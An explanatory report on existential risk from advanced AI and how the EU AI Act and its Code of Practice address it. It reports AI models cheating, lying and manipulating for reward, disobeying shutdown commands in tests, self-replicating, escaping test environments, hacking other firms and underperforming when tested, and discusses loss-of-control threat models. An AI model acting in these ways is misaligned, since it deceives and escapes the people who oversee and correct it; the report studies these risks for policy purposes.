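# Existential risk from advanced AI: what the EU, US and G7 rules cover, and what international regulation would have to add

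## What existential risk from AI is, and what a rule against it must do

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity could never recover. Some AI researchers, company heads and governments think this risk is serious enough to call for binding law or a treaty. Others think it is remote, and some think discussing it is itself harmful.

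A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that humanity would survive and could recover from. Each law that uses the term sets its own threshold, so an event that counts as a catastrophe in one jurisdiction may count as a serious accident in another. If a pandemic killed a hundred million people, the survivors could still find the cause, punish whoever was responsible and rewrite the rules. Nobody could do that after an existential catastrophe, because everyone would be dead or the survivors would no longer have the power to make such decisions.

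The idea is older than the technology. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at all intellectual work designs a still better machine, and so on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made its title a common term for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of experts, that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By September 2026 Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, had acknowledged in the prospectus for its share sale that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

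### The main routes

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The worry arises because developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing out its aims. The resulting system tends to do whatever earned the score, which may differ from what the developers wanted. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the standard training methods and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, says this gap is already visible. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he describes models that cheat, lie and manipulate people for a higher score, and that sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly.

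In a weak system such a fault is a nuisance, because somebody notices and switches the system off. A very capable system might prevent that. Being switched off would stop a system from finishing almost any task, so one that plans well enough could act to stay on and hide that it was doing so. For people to lose control permanently, the system would also need copies of itself on computers that its developer does not run, money, access to other networks, and perhaps people who follow its instructions.

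The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can copy themselves. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 shows success rates on self-replication tests rising from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute's researchers thought the models of that time were unlikely to replicate themselves outside a controlled setting, partly because they struggled to obtain and keep new computing resources. The researchers also had no evidence of any model trying to do so spontaneously.

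Loss of control becomes more pressing if AI progress speeds up. This would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research puts the number of people behind the field's biggest innovations in the double digits. A company with a model as good as those people could run thousands or millions of copies, have them design a better model, and repeat. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers put the resulting speed-up at two to twenty times, and Davidson thinks a thousand-fold gain in capability within a year is possible. These are guesses, because nobody has yet seen this process happen, but even a doubling of the pace would halve the time available to test a model or pass a law about it.

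Misuse happens when a person with bad intentions gets help from an AI model. The institute found that non-experts with access to AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus from scratch than those with only the internet. It also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Someone with a protocol would still have to make a weapon, and an outbreak could cause extinction only if the pathogen reached nearly everyone. Misuse in biology is therefore mainly a catastrophic risk, and an existential one only in the most extreme cases. It is harder to see how cyber attacks could pose an existential risk. They matter here mostly because they could cause catastrophes, such as the failure of power or hospitals, and because a system out of human control would use them.

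That skill is growing quickly. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months in the institute's earlier measurements, and in less than five months by February 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

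Irreversible concentration of power is the least technical route to existential catastrophe. Rulers have always needed other people, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep records, and regimes have fallen when enough of them refused. If AI systems could do this work, whoever controlled the best systems might not need anyone's cooperation, and automated surveillance could find opponents before they organised. The outcome would count as existential even if nobody died, provided the rest of humanity could never regain a say in how it is governed.

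Measures against the other routes can make this one worse. One way to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands is to let very few people build them, which concentrates power in those few. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI, defend competition between companies and nations partly as a counterweight to such concentration, according to *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek az emberi kontroll* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. They also warn that even an AI perfectly aligned with human aims could escape human direction if it far exceeded human understanding.

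Any of these routes could unfold gradually rather than in one dramatic event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions wear institutions down until they fail. Accumulative risks are hard to legislate against because there may be no single act to forbid.

### The case for concern

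The most recent official assessment is the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), sent on 29 November 2026 by the British institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They wrote that if development continues as it is, AI may improve faster than people's ability to supervise and restrain it, and that serious harm could follow, though they call this view highly uncertain. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* includes this passage. Burnham read two passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, before proposing a G20 agreement, and committee member Liam Byrne posted the transcript as *Today’s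 AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

Their evidence, summarised by the business magazine Inc. Russia, concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little help) that did nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. By September, running those agents at OpenAI's list prices would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic had recorded no case of AI developing a new model entirely alone.

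De Zoete and Burnikell see danger well before that point. Once AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can review, a company has to have other AI systems do the reviewing. An error they miss can affect the next generation of models, which then helps review the generation after it. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments learn late what the technology can do.

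The directors presented their conclusion as a conjecture, with substantial caveats. Scarce computing power, a lack of new training data, or the models' poor grasp of ambiguous results could each slow the process. Much of the data comes from the developers' own estimates. This last caveat matters most because hours of agent work measure effort, which may grow much faster than discovery. The letter establishes that the way AI companies work has changed sharply and that there is no proof anyone can keep such a process safe, but it gives no probability of disaster.

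Only individuals give probabilities, and these are personal judgements. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if humanity built AI as fast and as easily as it could. He hopes for better than that, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, but called the risk from existing models low. He gave the estimate in a public exchange in September 2026, which prompted AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known pessimists, give no percentage, but they state their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky,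 Soares and Sabien, 2026) counted the escapes of AI agents from company test environments that summer among the signs that matters were getting worse.

These figures should not be averaged. An AI takeover is a different event from everyone dying, Christiano's figure applies only if there are no precautions, and only Hubinger's has a date. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes wide disagreement among specialists about how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

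The worry is common among the people who build the systems. In a July 2026 letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies said there was "a real risk" of development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In November 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quoted an amended stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

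### The sceptics' case, and the replies to it

A sceptic can accept all of those measurements. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the fullest version of the sceptical argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control. In their view, forecasters fail to distinguish between inventing new methods, turning them into products, and getting organisations to adopt those products, which requires retraining staff and satisfying regulators. Adoption can be much slower than invention, especially where mistakes kill people, and the delay gives people time to find and fix faults. No company, they argue, would let a system run a power grid before it had proved itself in smaller jobs. They therefore think that scenarios in which an AI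 with a mistaken goal suddenly controls the world's resources ignore the earlier steps at which somebody would have refused to give it more control.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. A clever system can do only what its permissions and connections allow, and engineers have many ways to limit those, from monitoring and audits to automatic cut-outs, none of which depends on the system having good aims. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, questions the motive as well: a superintelligent machine, he argues, would have no drive to preserve itself unless someone programmed one in. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long doubted that language models can reason reliably, or that making them larger will yield general intelligence. (Marcus is no opponent of rules, and has called for an international AI agency himself.)

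Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI takeover, such as 10% or 50%, are feelings expressed as numbers. An insurer can estimate the risk of fire because there have been many fires, but nobody has a record of past AI takeovers or a tested theory from which to calculate the chance of one. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of such an estimate has been misled by its apparent precision.

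Critics also object to the practical effects of talking about extinction. Legislators have limited time, and the more they spend on a hypothetical superintelligence, the less they have for people whom faulty algorithms have already denied jobs or benefits. Critics from safety engineering add that AI companies use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without the strict meaning they have in aviation or nuclear power, to make claims that nobody can check look rigorous. Rules based on the risk may also benefit the companies that warn of it, since a company with billions in revenue can easily afford audits and months of compulsory testing that might bankrupt a newcomer. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restricting who may build AI would concentrate it in a few companies, each a single point of failure. Suspicion of the companies' motives is widespread enough that the former British minister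 Darren Jones, when calling for a treaty, felt obliged to mention claims of "marketing hype" ahead of a stock-market listing.

The argument from slow adoption has lost some force since 2025. It describes how technology reaches customers, whereas the institute's letter concerns models used only inside the companies that build them. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research without a procurement committee's approval and, in most places, without a regulator's, so society's slowness in adopting technology gives it little protection there. A sceptic can answer that research has its own bottlenecks, above all computing power, and de Zoete and Burnikell concede this. The disagreement therefore depends on the factual question of whether automated research leads to much faster progress, which results from the next year or two should help settle.

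Some experimental evidence counts against LeCun's point about motive. In tests that Anthropic reported in June 2025, models in some scenarios disobeyed direct commands to avoid shutdown or replacement. The researchers built artificial situations to see whether this could happen, so the tests do not measure how often it would happen in ordinary use. They do suggest that training can produce such a tendency without anyone intending it.

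The sceptics are right that nobody has a sound method for putting a probability on human extinction from AI, and Christiano's 50/50 estimate is no exception. But the lack of a sound estimate doesn't mean the risk is low, and governments prepare for some dangers, such as nuclear war, whose odds nobody can calculate either. Duties to test models, report incidents and give outside experts access impose a relatively light burden, and they produce the evidence that sceptics say is missing. Two of those sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor, favour measures that reduce uncertainty. Licences, caps on computing power, and a ban or slowdown would be far more burdensome, so the case for them depends much more on the size of the risk.

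The objection that existential risk diverts attention from present harms is weaker than it was when AI-assisted attacks were rare. Criminals are already doing harm with the AI capabilities that would make a runaway system dangerous, and a single duty to test for those capabilities would help against both threats. The objection that regulation would entrench large companies is stronger. A law can exempt small developers by applying only to models above a certain size, and training a frontier model is so expensive that compliance is unlikely to be what keeps newcomers out. The objection is harder to answer for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The institute considers them particularly hard to safeguard, and found that the gap between them and closed models had narrowed considerably. A strict rule might forbid open-weight models at the frontier, which would benefit the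 companies that keep their models closed.

### Why ordinary regulation struggles

Most law on dangerous products works partly by making companies pay after their products cause harm. A company that sells a faulty car pays damages and fines, and the prospect of paying makes it careful. This deterrent requires someone alive to sue, a court to hear the case and a defendant who can pay. Extinction would leave none of these, while a permanent loss of control may leave people alive but courts with no power over the AI.

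Liability becomes a weaker deterrent long before that point, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion takes a risk that could cause $1 trillion of damage. Even a perfectly enforced liability law could make it pay for only a tenth of the damage, so the firm has only a tenth of the incentive to be careful that it should have. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Liability is still useful for small and medium harms, including accidents that serve as warnings. For the largest harms, the rule must impose duties before the harm occurs, while a model is still in training or in use only inside the company.

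Regulators already try to prevent harm from medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors before it occurs. They learned what to require largely from past disasters, as when a crash investigation leads to safer aircraft. They cannot learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so they must base the rules on forecasts, tests and near misses. These rules will sometimes restrict a model that would have done no harm. This is the sceptics' complaint, and it is a real drawback of any such rule.

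Even a small yearly risk adds up over time. If the chance of existential catastrophe were, for illustration, 1% every year, the chance of getting through thirty years without one would be 0.99^30, or about 74%, which leaves about a 26% chance of catastrophe. At a tenth of that yearly risk, the thirty-year risk would be about 3%. No one knows the true figure, and it is unlikely to stay constant. But because risk accumulates, a rule that merely keeps the yearly risk low may be insufficient, which is why proponents want the risk to fall as capabilities rise.

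The harm also crosses borders. A virus released from a laboratory in one country can spread to others, and a copied model can run on computers anywhere. Even a state that regulates its own developers perfectly is therefore still exposed to harm from developers in other countries.

A few developers are also enough to create a substantial combined risk. If five developers each carry an independent 2% risk of causing an existential catastrophe over some period, the chance that all five avoid it is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 0.904. The total risk is therefore about 9.6%. A treaty that made four of them perfectly safe while the fifth stayed outside would remove almost four fifths of that risk, but a 2% chance of existential catastrophe would remain.

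If a weaker treaty bound all five developers and halved the risk of each, the total risk would be about 4.9%, compared with 2% if four were perfectly safe and the fifth stayed outside the treaty. A treaty's strictness can therefore matter more than whether everyone joins. But the example assumes that the outsider's risk stays at 2%. If customers and researchers move to the one developer free of the rules, and it hurries to exploit its lead, its risk may rise and offset part of the gain. And if all five rely on the same flawed safety technique, their risks are not independent. They would tend to fail together, and making four of them safe would help less than the calculation suggests.

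### Six questions to put to any rule

These difficulties yield six questions, which one can put to a statute, a voluntary code or a draft treaty alike.

1. Which risks does it cover? A rule against discrimination or fraud can be excellent and leave loss of control untouched. In a debate in the House of Lords that Westminster Brief carried, a peer quoted the AI Security Institute's worst case, a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems", and a rule that never mentions such a case gives nobody a duty to prevent it.

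2. When do its duties begin? If they begin when a product goes on sale, they miss the months in which a company uses its strongest model internally, and those are the months in which automated research would take place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed compulsory risk assessments for unreleased models, as Portfolio reported.

3. Who checks? Developers at present decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot verify whether they keep to it, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the institute's letter. With a harm that allows no second attempt, a false assurance may come to light only when it is too late to correct.

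4. Who can stop development? A regulator that can only fine a company afterwards has no remedy for an irreversible harm. Amodei would let an authority halt training or release above certain levels of capability wherever adequate safeguards are missing, even before anyone has identified an immediate danger.

5. Whom does it bind? One developer outside the rules may be enough to cause the harm, which is also Amodei's reason for preferring law to voluntary pledges. Between states the same reasoning leads to the two leading AI powers: Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) holds that Britain needs both the United States and China on board for global guardrails.

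6. Does it keep pace with the technology? Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, told the reporters of The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that what keeps her up at night is "the relative speed of the technology" compared with governments. If a capability doubles every five months, a law that takes two years to amend will lag it by a factor of almost thirty.

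## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation of June 2024, applies directly in all 27 member states. Most of it concerns AI products. It bans a few practices and sets safety rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amending package, the AI Omnibus, has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

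The AI Act addresses existential risk through a shorter chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are used in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The chapter's duties took effect in August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and does so through its AI Office.

### Which models face the strictest duties

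The strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Human extinction would meet that definition, but so would many lesser harms, and the Act does not rank them.

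According to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also uses a proxy, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. With 100,000 such chips, it would take less than three days.

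According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a provider (the Act's word for the developer that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that companies book computing power well ahead, so they should know before training ends whether a model will meet the condition. A provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the provider doesn't notify it.

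Article 55 gives the provider four duties. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks arising from the model's development, release or use (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). It must also report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. None of these provisions sets a limit on acceptable risk.

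### The Code's procedure, step by step

The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Its Safety and Security chapter is 40 pages long and contains ten commitments. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that worked on it.

A company that signs the Code begins with a safety framework, its written plan for finding and handling dangerous capabilities. It must finalize this plan within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The plan must include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that crosses the next danger level. Honest estimates give the regulator a forecast it could not easily make itself.

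Next the company identifies the risks. Whatever else it finds, it must always examine four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- large-scale cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or senior decision-makers.

The chapter defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model that creates or improves other AI systems by itself. The definition sensibly covers temporary losses as well as permanent ones, since a regulator would want to know about both. Concentration of power appears only among the examples a company should consider when it lists risks beyond the four that the chapter specifies.

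The company then has to analyse each risk by writing scenarios of how the harm could come about, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers must work at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as someone misusing the model to cause that harm would. They must also guard against the model performing below its ability when it detects a test. The estimate can be a probability or just a single word such as "moderate".

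The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and explain why its safeguards suffice at each level. For example, a company might set one level at a model that can copy itself to an outside server in tests, and require stronger containment before anyone uses such a model. The company must also leave a safety margin for capabilities that its tests missed and safeguards that fail. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed with development, release or use until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

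The chapter also requires testing by outside evaluators who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. They get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, for most risks, at least 20 business days to test it. A company can skip the outside test if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed the procedure (or that was on sale before the Code appeared), or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the company must give independent researchers free access. It may not retaliate against researchers who keep to the rules, and normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

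The company must include all of this in a model report and send it to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The report must also explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. It must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to use AI in further development over the next six months. A regulator would need this information to follow recursive self-improvement. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The company must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing has changed or it plans to release a stronger model in less than a month.

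The security commitments require a company, at minimum, to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against insiders and against outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include an AI model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. A company must plan for foreign intelligence services, which have far greater resources, only if it counts them among its "expected" attackers.

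After an incident, the deadline for a company's first report depends on the harm and is counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
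| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Near misses have no deadline of their own, which is a weakness in a rule against existential risk. But a company must reopen its risk assessment if a near miss undermines it.

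### Who signed, and what refusal changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the chapter relevant to existential risk. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

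A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Under *Article 55*, it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta therefore has the same four duties as OpenAI but has to devise its own way of proving that it meets them. Signing isn't proof of compliance either, as the Code's opening pages state, but it makes compliance cheaper and more predictable because a signatory knows roughly what the AI Office expects to see. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, whether or not their developers signed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

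### What the Commission can do

Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documents that a provider must keep and any further information needed to judge compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or have independent experts do so.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July, allows this access to cover model weights, source code and the hosting infrastructure, up to the same level that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also order a provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the inspectors test. Few public bodies have had such rights over a frontier developer.

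The Commission's strongest step is under Article 93, which lets it request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine. In urgent cases the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. A company that built something dangerous while fully following a framework that appeared to be approved could dispute that finding.

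Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face at most €600 million, which it might treat as a cost of staying ahead of competitors. Losing access to European customers would hurt more, so the power to restrict a model is probably the stronger deterrent.

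### The record since August 2026

The Commission used its powers within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information about safety, security and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The other concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

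The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Some providers received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which frontier developers have had to answer formally.

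In October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The best known of these incidents was the attack on the software platform Hugging Face, discussed in a later section. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. By 24 November, the Commission had questioned both companies about safety incidents, and campaign groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

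Requests and questions are the mildest enforcement steps. Four months is also a short time, and a regulator that ordered a model's withdrawal without evidence would probably lose in court. The more worrying constraint is staff. Of the AI Office's 140 employees, 40 worked on AI safety in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They have to read every frontier developer's reports, check its tests and, where necessary, run their own on models that few people outside the companies understand. Chatham House describes regulators who lack the computing power and technical staff to do this and so depend on what developers report. The Commission now has the legal authority to go beyond such self-reporting, but it still needs engineers to use that authority.

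### Where the Act stops

The Act deliberately excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which compares the old and new texts, shows that the Omnibus kept this exclusion. The exclusion applies to systems, and only to those used "exclusively" for these purposes, so a company that sells the same model to an army and to the public still has duties for the public version. A model built solely for a defence ministry would probably fall outside the Act. The Code adds a smaller gap by letting a developer black out parts of its model report where national security law requires it, which for an American company could mean American law.

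The Act also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. This is reasonable for most software, because an unfinished product on an engineer's computer harms nobody. For frontier AI, however, it may mean that the Act does not cover the months of internal use before release.

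It is unclear whether that internal use counts as research or as use of a finished model. The argument that the Act covers it rests partly on Recital 97, in the Act's preamble. The recital exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes. Article 55 also mentions risks from "development". And a company that uses an unreleased model to write code for its next product is using the model as a tool rather than studying it, and that tool is arguably essential to something the company will sell.

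A company has good arguments that the Act does not cover a model it keeps in-house. Recitals help judges interpret a law but create no duties by themselves, whereas the research exclusion is in the operative text. The Act also regulates providers that put models on the EU market, and a model that has never left a data centre in Texas has not been put on that market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union, but no court has ruled on how far that extension reaches.

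Coverage looks fairly strong for an internal version of a model already on sale in Europe, because the Code treats all versions that contribute to the risk as one model, including those with no safeguards. It looks weak for a new model that the developer keeps to itself. This second case is more dangerous, yet the rules give companies an incentive to choose it, because a company unsure whether its strongest model would pass could avoid the question by not releasing it.

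Even where the rules clearly apply, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code has no equivalent of the numerical safety targets that nuclear regulators use, so two developers could draw opposite conclusions from the same test results while each followed its own framework. Competition makes this worse, because a company with looser criteria may release its model before a stricter rival does. The drafters left the limit to the companies because nobody can yet calculate the probability that a given model escapes human control, so a legal limit of one in a million would be impossible to check. Requiring developers to publish a summary of their framework and justify it to the AI Office at least exposes weak reasoning. The Commission could go further by rejecting inadequate criteria, and much of the Code's effect will depend on whether it does.

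A developer that dislikes an order can also leave the European market. Its duties there would largely end, and it could continue its training runs elsewhere. In 2024 Meta said it would not release an image-capable version of its Llama model in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The Commission's leverage can be no greater than the value of European sales, and a developer that believed it was close to superintelligence might give up those sales to continue its work.

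Withdrawal also fails for open-weight models, because a recall order cannot delete copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. The only effective check on these models is the one before release. The Act rightly does not exempt open-source models with systemic risk from its documentation duties, as the European Commission's *Article 53* confirms.

### What can be said for it, and whether others copy it

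Despite these gaps, the Act is the only law in the G7 that combines binding rules, a code that names loss of control as a risk every signatory must assess, and an authority that can withdraw a frontier model from a market of about 450 million people. California's law, covered in the next section, also addresses models that evade their developers' control, but it gives no one a comparable power to withdraw them. The EU's combination matters because a company that expects an inspector with employee-level access has a reason to test honestly beforehand.

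The Act can also have effects outside Europe without stopping development. Developers generally train one model for the whole world and adapt it slightly for each market. If the AI Office's questions lead OpenAI to find a dangerous tendency before release, users in Brazil and Japan benefit too. And if a developer had to keep a model out of Europe on safety grounds, that would alarm customers and governments elsewhere. These are good reasons to enforce the Act fully, but they apply only if the developer wants to sell the model, and not if it keeps the model inside the company.

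Supporters of the Act often argue that EU rules spread beyond the EU, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect". Companies may apply a European standard everywhere because running two versions costs more, and other governments may write it into their own laws. Both happened with EU data protection rules after 2018.

For AI, Chatham House finds the effect "has yet to materialize". The EU has few frontier developers and makes few advanced chips, so critics can portray it as regulating an industry based mostly elsewhere. Many governments that might have followed the EU have dropped hard regulation or sought deals with Washington or Beijing to secure investment and access to the technology. Within the EU, France and Germany lobbied to soften the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations.

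South Korea and Brazil are counterexamples. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 and, like the EU's, sets duties for high-impact uses and for models trained with very large amounts of compute. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with graded risk categories in December 2024. But neither country is home to the companies whose models most worry the British institute, and a similar structure is weak evidence that a country has adopted Europe's rules on loss of control.

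The effect on companies is more plausible, but companies also influenced the Code. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, two years before the Code, and the Code built on that practice. The EU added a legal duty and an authority entitled to see the full document. Chatham House calls the Code highly contested and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure because it is non-binding. That is true of the Code but less so of the duties in Article 55, which would still apply if every signatory withdrew from the Code. Among states, the choices of the United States and China matter most, and neither shows any sign of copying the Act.

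### The Act's answers to the six questions

1. Which risks does it cover? Loss of control, biological and other mass-casualty weapons, and cyber attacks all have an explicit place in the Code. Irreversible concentration of power is optional in practice.

2. When do its duties begin? Notification can begin before training ends, and the Code covers a model's whole life. The full report is due only at release, and the position of a model that never reaches the market is unsettled.

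3. Who checks? The developer does most of the testing and outside evaluators repeat some of it. The AI Office can inspect everything, but with 40 safety staff it will have to choose its cases.

4. Who can stop development? In effect, only the developer, by applying its own criteria. The Commission can demand safeguards and close the EU market to a model, but the Act gives it no express power to halt a training run.

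5. Whom does it bind? Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. It does not bind armed forces, or developers that stay away from Europe.

6. Does it keep pace with the technology? Better than most laws. The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new Act, and has it under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods instead of fixed tests. But a company need reassess its framework only once a year unless something prompts it sooner, and at the British institute's latest measured pace the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would grow more than fivefold in that time.

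## The United States: voluntary federal measures and binding state laws

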